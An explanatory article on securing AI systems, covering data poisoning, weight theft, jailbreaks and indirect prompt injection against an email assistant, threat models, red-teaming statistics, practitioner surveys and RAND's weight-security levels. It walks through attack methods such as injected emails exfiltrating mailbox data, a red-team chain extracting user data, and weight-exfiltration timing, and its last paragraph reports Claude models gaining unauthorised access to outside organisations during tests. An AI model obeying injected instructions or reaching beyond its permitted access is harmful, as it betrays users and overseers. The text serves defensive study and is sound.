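# The expertise needed to secure AI systems, and how safeguard results are reported

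## AI systems, their attackers and the skills of their defenders

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from people who want to copy them, get forbidden help from them or turn them against their own users. It draws on two fields. Traditional security protects networks, software, accounts and data with methods older than machine learning. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on trained models and defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) hold that securing an AI system will take both. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of a trained model and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity.

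People disagree about which field matters more in practice. They also disagree about how a developer should present a safeguard, a technical measure against misuse of an AI system or attacks on its users. Some developers announce that they have solved a problem, while others say only that their safeguard held against certain attackers under certain conditions.

### The parts of an email assistant

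A company's staff might use an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what text comes next. The assistant summarises each employee's inbox and can send messages for them. Different attackers target different parts of the assistant.

Developers collect much of a model's training data from the web. An attacker who controls some of that text can plant a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears, which is called data poisoning. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Checking cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change when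 a file changes) detects the replacement and is routine security work. Finding text that was already poisoned when the dataset was compiled is a hard machine-learning problem.

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone who copies them has the model and can retrain it to drop its refusals. Stealing the file from a server is an ordinary intrusion, so the defence is mostly access control and close monitoring of the people and machines that can reach the file. A company that rents its model can do little to protect the weights, because the developer holds them. Model extraction is a slower approach, in which the attacker sends many queries and infers facts about the weights from the answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial language models this way, which is far less than the whole model.

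Attackers can also target the trained model's behaviour. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets round the refusal. The attacker is the user, such as an employee who wants the assistant to write malware. A universal jailbreak works across a broad class of forbidden requests, which makes it much more valuable than one that works only once. Defenders respond with more training and with classifiers, models used to detect and block forbidden requests or answers. Building and measuring these defences is machine-learning work.

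The surrounding application combines the company's instructions, the employee's request and the retrieved emails into a single text and passes it to the model. This makes prompt injection possible, where a stranger sends an email containing instructions and the model follows them against the employee's wishes. Security researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant and the user is usually the victim. Defending against it requires someone who knows how models respond to odd text and someone, often a different person, who can design the application so that a bad response does little harm.

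How much harm an attack can do depends on the tools, the functions that the model can call, such as "send email". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would then have no more right to send company messages than the stranger has. This is traditional access control, and it works whether or not the model follows malicious instructions in the email. It also makes the assistant less useful, since answering strangers' emails is a good part of what the company bought it for.

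AI systems run on servers and accounts that are as vulnerable to stolen passwords and unpatched machines as any other network. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison endorsed a list of precautions for people who leave AI coding agents running unattended, which were to run the agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), restrict its outgoing network traffic, monitor it, and keep passwords and keys out of its reach. A competent administrator could do all of that without knowing how AI models are trained.

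### What each kind of specialist knows

In *Two of the world's fastest-growing skills are in the same job description*, Johnson recalls that for most of the last decade the two groups went to different conferences and worked in different teams. She is an executive at a security vendor, so this is an impression from one side of the industry. Interviews and surveys of practitioners give better evidence.

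Machine-learning engineers know training, evaluation and statistical failure. They expect that a model that does well on average will still fail on some unusual inputs, and they know how to estimate how often this will happen. Traditional security staff know access control, isolation, monitoring and incident response. They expect an intruder to get in somewhere and plan for what the intruder can reach next.

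Suppose a hostile email gets an AI assistant to forward a payroll file to an outsider. The security team will cut off the assistant's mail access, pull the logs and look for other recipients. The machine-learning team will try to reproduce the failure with variations on the email, measure how often each one works, and retrain the model or adjust a classifier. The security team can stop the leak alone, but nobody will know whether a reworded email would start it again. If the machine-learning team works alone, the next version of the model may be better, but the attacker will still have the file and perhaps a password that was in it.

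Each group also has habits that mislead it here. David C has met many security professionals with web experience who assume that prompt injection resembles an older web flaw with a known fix. Research on language models often measures security against a fixed list of attacks, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's tests of its own models. Security staff would find a fixed list odd, because real attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

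### Patching a bug, retraining a behaviour

SQL injection is the older web flaw. Websites use the SQL language to query their databases, and in an injection attack a visitor types SQL commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A developer can read the code, see that every query has this form and be confident that the flaw is fixed. Many software bugs are messier, but there is usually a faulty line to change and a way to check the change.

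A language model has no such line. According to David C, the model makes no distinction between data and instructions; there is only the next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers can train the model to favour the employee's request over commands in an email, which helps. But training shifts probabilities across an enormous number of weights, and nobody can read the weights afterwards to confirm that the unwanted behaviour has gone, so engineers can only test examples and count how often it appears.

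A low failure rate gives less protection than it seems to when an attacker can try many times. If training reduces the failure rate to one in 10,000 hostile emails, an attacker who sends 10,000 of them still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each email's chance is independent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should do better.

The pessimism also has a theoretical basis. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, though that prompt may be very hard to find. Defences can still be useful, because many attackers give up when an attack costs more than it is worth. Shi and colleagues believe training alone cannot fully solve the weakness, and they aim to make attacks harder and more expensive. Developers can also put firm limits on the software around the model,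 such as a rule that the assistant may send mail only to colleagues.

### Writing down the attacker

To judge whether a defence is good enough, its builders need a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and can access, and how much they can spend. In the literature, a white-box attacker knows everything about the AI model, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere between.

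Shi and colleagues wrote a threat model for Google's language model Gemini when it handles a user's email and calendar. A version for the company assistant, with an invented budget, could read as follows.

- Goal: make the assistant send private information from an employee's mailbox or conversation to an address that the attacker controls.
- Knowledge: the attacker can guess common requests ("summarise my unread emails"), knows roughly which tools the assistant has and has read about its defences, but does not know the private information.
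- Access: the attacker can email any employee and can practise on the same model. They cannot type into an employee's assistant, enter the company network or alter the weights.
- Budget: 5,000 practice queries and a week of one skilled person's time.

Since the attacker does not know the secret in advance, they need one email that works across many inboxes. In Shi and colleagues' formal version, the attacker looks for the hostile text x that maximises the average of A(M(u, d, x), d) over all the requests and secrets they might meet, where M is the model, u is the employee's request and d is the private data. The score A is 1 if the model makes a correctly formed function call that carries d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. A model that only prints the text of such a call has not failed by this standard.

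This threat model excludes dishonest employees, people who steal model weights and people who poison training data. A company that defends the assistant perfectly against the outsider still does not know how well it would withstand these other attackers.

### Tests and what their numbers mean

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission. The method that takes the least effort is a static test, which runs a fixed list of known attacks. Anyone can repeat it and use it to compare two models. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence in place. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which participants kept adapting their emails to make a simulated assistant call tools without authorisation. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on their static set failed after small changes to the attack.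 Static tests had also created false confidence in earlier work on image classifiers.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the attacker succeeds. These two ways of counting can produce very different figures. Shi and colleagues generated made-up conversations that each contained a different secret, such as a passport number, and used software to refine hostile text. They then tested the text on 500 conversations that they had not used to refine it. When Gemini 2.0 had no defences, at least one of their three methods produced a text that worked on over 70% of the conversations in every scenario.

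That figure covers only the best text that each method found, and the rate would have been lower if the Google team had counted every failed draft. The test also left out the guardrails around the public version of Gemini. The number of attempts matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result.

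A safeguard can also easily achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything, so testers count false positives, which are harmless requests or messages that it blocks. A filter with a false-positive rate of 5% would block five of every hundred harmless emails, which an office might find too disruptive. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to measure robustness and usefulness together, but they concede that neither of two defences may be clearly better overall if each does better on one measure.

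No single defence stops every attack, so developers combine several, an approach called layered defence or defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. For the email assistant, the outermost layer might be a mail filter like the one Microsoft (2026) announced in July, which quarantines messages that try to manipulate AI assistants. Behind it would come the model's own training, a classifier, limits on the tools and a log that somebody reads.

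Layered safeguards may fail together more often than the Swiss cheese model suggests, because a classifier is often itself a language model and can fall for the same text as the model it guards. Layers can also interfere with each other. Willison discussed a case in which a classifier let a coding agent start a malicious process, then blocked the agent's command to stop it.

### Three ways to report a defence

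A developer who has built and tested a defence may tell the public that it ends a whole class of attack. This complete-fix claim gives readers a plain answer they can act on, but no warning of where the defence might fail. Such a claim is reasonable for parameterised queries as a defence against SQL injection, but David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

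A conditional claim is that the defence works against a stated threat model, as far as a stated test could show. Readers can see and check the limits, but they must judge for themselves whether their own attackers resemble the ones in the test. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, gives a fair idea of what such a claim includes: what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer considered, what it assumes, the evidence, and a plan for testing again. In an invented example, the email assistant's company might report that outsiders with 5,000 practice queries extracted private data from 4 of 500 test inboxes, that the filters blocked 1% of harmless messages, and that the company will repeat the test after every model update.

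The developer can also publish no result. This may make readers slightly safer, because attackers learn nothing about the defence, but readers then have no basis for judging it or comparing it with another. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the developer show the full justification to relevant outside reviewers and publish a version that keeps some details secret, with redactions where necessary.

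## Who secures machine-learning systems: interviews and surveys

Since 2020, researchers have asked the people who build and protect machine-learning systems what they know about attacks on those systems. The samples are small, and many participants worked on forecasting models and classifiers rather than assistants that read email. Still, the interviews show where builders and defenders leave gaps and why employers do little to close them.

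### What practitioners lacked

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some organisations one person did both jobs. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

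Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction has 25 out of 28, which looks like a slip.) Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted adversarial attacks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this assumption came from traditional software, which analysts expect large companies to stress-test before release. One analyst thought the subject looked futuristic: "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." Spearphishing, which is fraudulent email aimed at a particular person, and malware may well have been the more pressing threats for that analyst's employer.

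The sample had no start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. If anything, these organisations should have been better prepared than the average company.

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. They asked the participants to draw the systems they worked on and discuss possible threats. A short test confirmed that the participants knew machine learning well, but they were familiar with few of the attacks in the research literature. They also mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security problems, and might mention fooling a classifier and cryptographic keys in the same sentence.

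In the literature review *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) warns that people who confuse the two fields may overrate established security measures. For example, a company might believe that encrypting its training data prevents poisoning, but encryption does not protect against text that was already malicious when the company collected it. Appel also cites a study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named.

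But the start-up employees described whole workflows, with several models and data sources, while most academic research examines one model in isolation. Their view is closer to how a security engineer would look at the system. The group was narrow, though, with 14 men and one woman, most of them with doctorates. Two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so the study does not cover how large firms differ.

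Neither study explains very well why defences are missing. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers, nearly all through the freelancing site Upwork, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. Their advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it.

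The participants lacked incentives and clear responsibility as much as knowledge. They learned what their projects, clients and degrees required, which rarely included attacks on models. Security training at work covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered attacks on models at university, but none could describe a concrete defence. One engineer considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Companies often left it unclear who should defend a model, and the machine-learning and security teams had little contact.

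One participant, who worked on military data, was an exception in almost every way. This person saw attacks regularly, had colleagues who were experts in both fields and had to convince outside data providers that the problem was real. The participant said it "sounds like a boogeyman" to many other engineers. People may learn about these attacks when they have to face them, so ignorance elsewhere could partly reflect a lack of attacks. Attacks could also be going unnoticed, since none of the participants monitored their models for them.

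The interviews are good evidence that certain barriers exist and of how they work, but they don't show how many companies face them or how many attacks would fail if the barriers were removed. Mink and colleagues set out to identify barriers, not to measure how common they are, and the Upwork freelancers they interviewed may be younger and more often male than the profession as a whole. Even if the 21 interviewees had been a random sample, the true share of practitioners with a defence could have been as high as about 24% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval). Going without a defence might also be reasonable in some cases, since a model that forecasts sales from a company's own accounts gives outsiders little to attack.

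### Does a security background change people's concern?

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) tried to link people's attitudes to their training. They surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Nine had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so most had worked in both.

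The survey had five hypotheses:

- A background in security, machine learning or privacy influences concern about attacks on models.
- Professionals learn about these attacks from capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles.
- Companies' current policies follow good security practice for these attacks.
- Non-technical factors such as ethics and money matter when companies adopt defences.
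- Technical factors such as accuracy and speed matter too.

Kakkad and colleagues found no support for the hypotheses about contests and company policies. None of the 12 participants mentioned contests as a source. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in their own machine-learning projects. The answers fitted the last two hypotheses, which is unsurprising because few people would call ethics or accuracy unimportant.

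Their main claim, on the first hypothesis, is an "expertise effect", in which security education and experience are associated with concern about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background is not. The statistics do not support this claim, which would otherwise be useful evidence about whom to hire.

Kakkad and colleagues misapplied Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples. The test should give a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as unusual as the observed one if the two variables were unrelated. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues instead calculated the chance of getting exactly the table they observed, which is often small even when the variables are unrelated.

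For example, seven of the 12 had security education. There are 792 ways to pick seven people out of 12, and 28 of these produce the observed table, which gives the paper's figure of 0.035. The test must also count another 29 that produce even less likely tables, so the correct p-value is 57/792, or about 0.07. The same correction changes the other results, as the table below shows.

| Background | Called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning | Figure in the paper | Correct p-value |
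|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 3 of 9 with it, 1 of 3 without | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 1 of 7 with it, 3 of 5 without | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning work | 3 of 10 with it, 1 of 2 without | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine-learning education | 3 of 4 with it, 1 of 8 without | 0.056 | 0.07 |

(The p-values for work use the paper's separate bands of years, not a simple yes or no. The appendix also numbers some questions inconsistently, so the last row relies on matching its figure to the one in the main text.)

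Security education and machine-learning education had about the same association with the ratings, and neither association was statistically significant at the usual threshold. People with a security education were less likely to choose the top rating, which is weak evidence against the claim. The question also asked how relevant security is to machine learning, not how worried respondents were about attacks. With 12 people, the data are compatible with a large effect of either background or with no effect.

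The paper's second study gave 15 students, all enthusiasts for security or hacking contests, 15 minutes for each of two puzzles. Twelve solved the first, which involved training a small classifier, but none solved the second, which involved poisoning one. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. This is encouraging for teachers, but the students had just spent half an hour on puzzles designed to make the connection, and there was no comparison group. The change in opinion also doesn't show whether they would defend a real system any better.

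### Surveys from bodies that sell training

Professional bodies survey far more people, but they ask about skills in general and have a stake in the results. ISC2, a membership body that sells security certificates, polled over 16,000 professionals for its 2025 workforce study, according to Computer Weekly's *Constrained budgets left security teams short-handed in 2025* (2025). In its announcement of the results, ISC2 (2025) said skills had become a more pressing concern than headcount.

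SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* reports that 41% of respondents named AI as the most pressing skills need, ahead of cloud security at 36%. It also reports that 88% had experienced at least one incident or operational problem that, in their own judgment, was linked to a skills shortage. Computer Weekly stressed constrained budgets as a cause of the shortage, and more certificates would not address that cause.

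The published 41% figure does not separate two meanings of "AI skills", so it cannot show how many employers want people who can secure AI systems. A security analyst who uses a language model to sort through alerts needs to know when to trust it, while someone who protects a language model from hostile emails needs to know how attackers manipulate it.

The other large survey has the same weakness. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports on about 1,000 respondents. 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches that they tied directly to such gaps. SANS sells security courses and its partner GIAC sells certificates, so both stand to gain from the conclusion that the real crisis is what teams don't know. This does not make the figures false, but an outside body might have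 asked different questions.

A smaller survey of 856 professionals by ISC2 (2026) found that 62% did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, while 26% thought it had. This finding is about AI as a tool in security work, so it does not directly support the claim that securing AI systems themselves requires foundational skills.

### "You can't patch a brain"

Many people in AI security believe that AI failures are so different from software failures that security teams need someone who understands machine learning. Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection contest that collected over 600,000 attacks, makes this case in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He argues that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". After fixing a bug in ordinary code, he writes, a developer can be 99.99% sure that it is gone, but after trying to fix one in an AI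 model, the developer can be 99.99% sure that it is still there. He concludes that a company needs someone who understands the problem, probably an AI researcher and not a "classical security person".

The percentages are rhetorical rather than measured, and many ordinary patches fail, but the interviews give his argument some support. The analysts who trusted TensorFlow to be secure by default were applying a rule that is reasonable for traditional software but did not hold in this case. David C sees a similar mistake among security professionals with web experience.

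Shukla, Parada and Pearlson conducted 20 interviews at 15 organisations for *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack* and found that unexpected results make machine-learning systems hard to secure. Companies often use machine learning to find patterns that people would not expect, so when a model produces a strange answer, a manager may not be able to tell whether it is a new finding, a mistake or the result of an attack. Security staff normally look for departures from expected behaviour, which is hard when nobody can say what to expect. Interviewees also wanted an accepted measure of how secure such a system is, but none existed.

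It is less clear that hiring a machine-learning expert would solve this. Shukla and colleagues interviewed developers, managers and security experts, and the problem they describe has no known solution. Schulhoff himself says that the best AI researchers in the world cannot make models fully resistant to attack. An expert can still offer a realistic idea of how the model might fail and some skepticism about exaggerated product claims.

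His practical advice is also closer to traditional security than his conclusion suggests. Most of the prompt-injection vulnerabilities he sees come from poor security practice, such as running untrusted code without a sandbox or giving a system access to data it should not have. He tells companies to fix permissions and to test the places where models connect to other software. He thinks attacks on the model itself will not be a concern for 99% of deployments, because a chatbot with no access to private data or tools can do little damage.

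These positions are more compatible than they first appear. Security staff can restrict what a model can access, but they need machine-learning knowledge to decide how much to restrict. A team that wrongly believes its new filter has solved prompt injection might let an assistant send mail to any address, and access controls would not correct that mistake because they only enforce the permissions the team sets.

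Schulhoff has his own commercial interest. He sells courses, a certificate in AI red-teaming and private testing, and the post advertises all of them. In February 2026 he added a note saying that his description of one defence, CaMeL, was wrong. His advice on permissions is more credible because readers can follow it without buying anything from him.

### Real attackers and simple methods

Others would put ordinary security first, because most real attackers do not use the sophisticated methods that are common in the research literature. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), who included staff from Meta and two security companies, point to abundant evidence that attackers prefer simpler tactics. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. An attacker who can calculate gradients can use them to improve an attack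 step by step, but calculating them usually requires full access to the model.

Some of that evidence comes from phishing, where criminals imitate the web pages of banks and other companies to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector and found that the criminals had used basic tricks, such as cropping or masking parts of the page and stretching logos. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real attacks rather than laboratory experiments. However, it covers only one kind of detector, and criminals who fool a phishing filter may behave differently from people who want a language model to reveal private data.

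*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that watch network traffic for intruders, repeats the claim, citing Apruzzese's work to say that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. This restates earlier findings and covers only gradient-based evasion of these systems. Defenders may also struggle to tell from a successful evasion how the attacker devised it, so a lack of evidence is weaker here than it would be for stolen passwords.

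Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report similar findings in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused harmful requests made in text but often complied when the request was part of an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with simple techniques and to attack the whole system, because real adversaries are more likely to do the same.

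The evidence is limited because the attackers were Microsoft's own staff. Their successes show that simple methods can work, but not how often criminals use them. The argument about access is also weaker for models with published weights, since anyone can calculate gradients on those.

A simple attack can be hard to defend against. Someone can write a jailbreak by hand in plain English, with no mathematics, and a network administrator still won't know how to stop the model from obeying it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the phishing tricks relied on "domain expertise", meaning the criminals' knowledge of their trade. The finding that attackers rarely compute gradients is a good reason to spend less on defences against gradient attacks, but a weak reason to leave machine-learning staff out of the defence.

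The practitioner studies support the claim about priorities. The analyst who worried about spearphishing was describing the attacks the company actually faced. Two of the 12 professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues thought companies could avoid attacks by following basic security practice. These are opinions, and people who do not monitor their models are poorly placed to know how often anyone attacks those models. But a company that has not yet restricted its AI system's access to data probably has cheaper things to fix than the model's resistance to unusual inputs.

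### One expert or two teams

The remaining view is that neither security skills nor machine-learning skills are especially scarce, but employers cannot find people who have both. The security executive Johnson's description of the two professions' separate conferences and teams fits this view. Kakkad and colleagues recommend teaching security as part of machine-learning courses, and Schulhoff suggests retraining a company's existing security team as an alternative to hiring an expert.

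One of Microsoft's operations shows why the combination is useful. The testers used prompt injection to learn about a system's internal functions, used it again to make the model write a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this depended on hand-written prompts and a view of the whole system. Someone testing only the model or only the servers might have missed the attack, seeing just some odd answers in the first case or a program running with its intended permissions in the second.

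The interviews also suggest that employing both kinds of specialist is not enough. The 28 organisations in the 2020 study had developers building models and people securing the infrastructure, yet only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Several of the freelancers assumed that security had nothing to do with their models, and companies often kept the two teams apart. In such cases, poor communication between developers and security staff may be a bigger problem than a lack of skill.

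A company that needs both security and machine-learning expertise can hire one person who knows both fields or have two people work closely together. Traditional software offers a precedent for the second option. In 2002, after a computer worm had exploited a single-line error in its web server, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. The developers did not have to become security experts first. The company's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of routine checks for developers, grew out of this work. Kumar and colleagues report that known vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. These are Microsoft's own figures, and other changes between versions may have contributed to the declines.

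Pairing specialists may not work as well for machine learning, because a developer cannot check a model line by line. None of the practitioner studies compares how well teams of paired specialists and teams led by someone trained in both fields protect the same system. For now, the case for rare hybrid experts rests mostly on interviews about what goes wrong without them and on surveys by organisations with an interest in training them.

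## Protecting model weights and test environments

Protecting model weights is the part of AI security closest to ordinary computer security. Isolating a model during testing is similar work, at least in principle. Traditional security skills should therefore be more likely to be enough for these tasks than for other parts of AI security.

### What a thief gains

A company that sells access to a model can read customers' requests, run classifiers on the answers and close accounts. These safeguards work only because the model runs on servers that the company controls. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without them and train away its refusals. The company can't patch or recall the stolen copy.

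Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. By early 2024 at least one leading model had leaked, and arguably two. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

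### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Any security team would be familiar with most of them, such as exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, bribing employees, breaking into buildings and compromising suppliers. Only five are specific to AI, including model extraction and tampering with machine-learning software before an AI company installs it.

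That count favours traditional security, but it doesn't show how likely each route is. The experts largely agreed that nobody knew how feasible the five AI-specific routes were, and RAND thinks this should worry anyone who wants assurance. A strong defence against one route also gives little protection against the others. A company could keep every intruder off its main servers and still lose the weights if a researcher left a copy somewhere less secure.

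RAND then estimated which routes were realistic for five classes of attacker and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login for sensitive accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
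| SL3 | Organised criminals, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

A claim to have reached one of these levels applies only to the attackers specified for that level. RAND also words its definitions cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

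The levels are based on expert judgement rather than on attacks against systems built to each specification. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a standard.

### How far outsiders can check

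Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. For security, ASL-3 means being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's report on the new protections includes criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies among these attackers, but excludes states that target the company specifically.

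This is close to RAND's SL3, with one important gap. SL3 covers insiders in general, including disgruntled employees, but Anthropic covered only "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people without access to the systems that process the weights. This excluded anyone who had such access or could request it for a limited time, although these employees are the best placed to steal the weights. The company did make theft harder for them by requiring a physical security key, a written reason and a second person's approval for access, which expired automatically.

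The report says that 5.2% of employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the 5% minimum in Anthropic's own standard. It also lists several certificates and says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the design of the controls, but it doesn't give their findings. An outsider can confirm that a company holds a certificate such as ISO 27001, but that certificate mainly covers how a company manages security. It is therefore weak evidence that organised criminals would fail to steal the weights, though Anthropic did not claim total assurance.

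Later statements don't make the level any easier to check. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to research know-how but says only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the framework's lower levels. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by early April the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. One reason was that its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

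The post does not say which of RAND's levels the company has reached. It reports "reducing" the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but does not say how many remain. At RAND's SL3, nobody should have permanent access to the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still lists preventing theft among the areas where the company needs to improve quickly.

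### Slowing a thief down

Their size makes model weights harder to steal than most company secrets. The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte or more, whereas a customer list fits in a single email. The text that a model sends to its users is also tiny compared with the weights, so a network administrator can cap outgoing traffic at a speed that suits text but makes copying the weights very slow.

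Copying a terabyte of model weights at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, so a thief could finish over a weekend. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days, which gives monitoring software and staff much longer to detect and stop the steady outgoing traffic. The slower connection can still carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second, assuming about four bytes per token.

RAND proposes much tighter caps. At SL4, cables with limited bandwidth might restrict all output from a protected site to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that averages about 13 kilobits a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for ten users receiving 40 each. A popular service would need many separately protected sites. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective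 and very harmful to legitimate use.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte, though. Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, and RAND warns that a version with four bits per weight may still perform well. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size, and a thief could transfer it out in 23 days instead of 93. Some models use only some of their parts to process each token, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous by itself. Stealing a compressed copy of that quarter would take about six days. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are. A network engineer can enforce a cap, but estimating how small a useful copy could be requires someone who understands models.

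The amount that could be stolen also depends on the number of accounts. For SL3, RAND suggests that up to 50 approved researchers could each take a gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 accounts together could remove 600 gigabytes in a year. That is far more than the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example of a safe total, and the compressed copy could be removed in five months.

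A traffic cap is also useless if nobody monitors the traffic, if a thief walks out with a disk, or if another copy of the model is on a server without a cap. It does little against distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the old one's answers, because those answers leave by the normal route. Research know-how can leak in a short conversation. An attacker might also use the model where it is, and a few extra conversations would hardly add to the traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors allegedly used their own access to reach Mythos, which the company had restricted to selected organisations, and then let colleagues in.

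When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it called its own caps on outbound data "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough, over time, to make it very difficult to steal the weights without detection. Presumably they were not that low yet, and the company gave no figures. It did report that setting the caps had the side benefit of forcing staff to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic singled out the caps, among more than 100 security controls, as more specific to protecting weights.

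By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This setting controls whether data can leave, while the caps limit how fast permitted data can leave, so the setting does not show whether the caps have reached their target.

### Tests with an open internet connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations while being tested for hacking ability. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking so that the tests would show what they could do, which left isolation as the main protection for everyone outside the tests.

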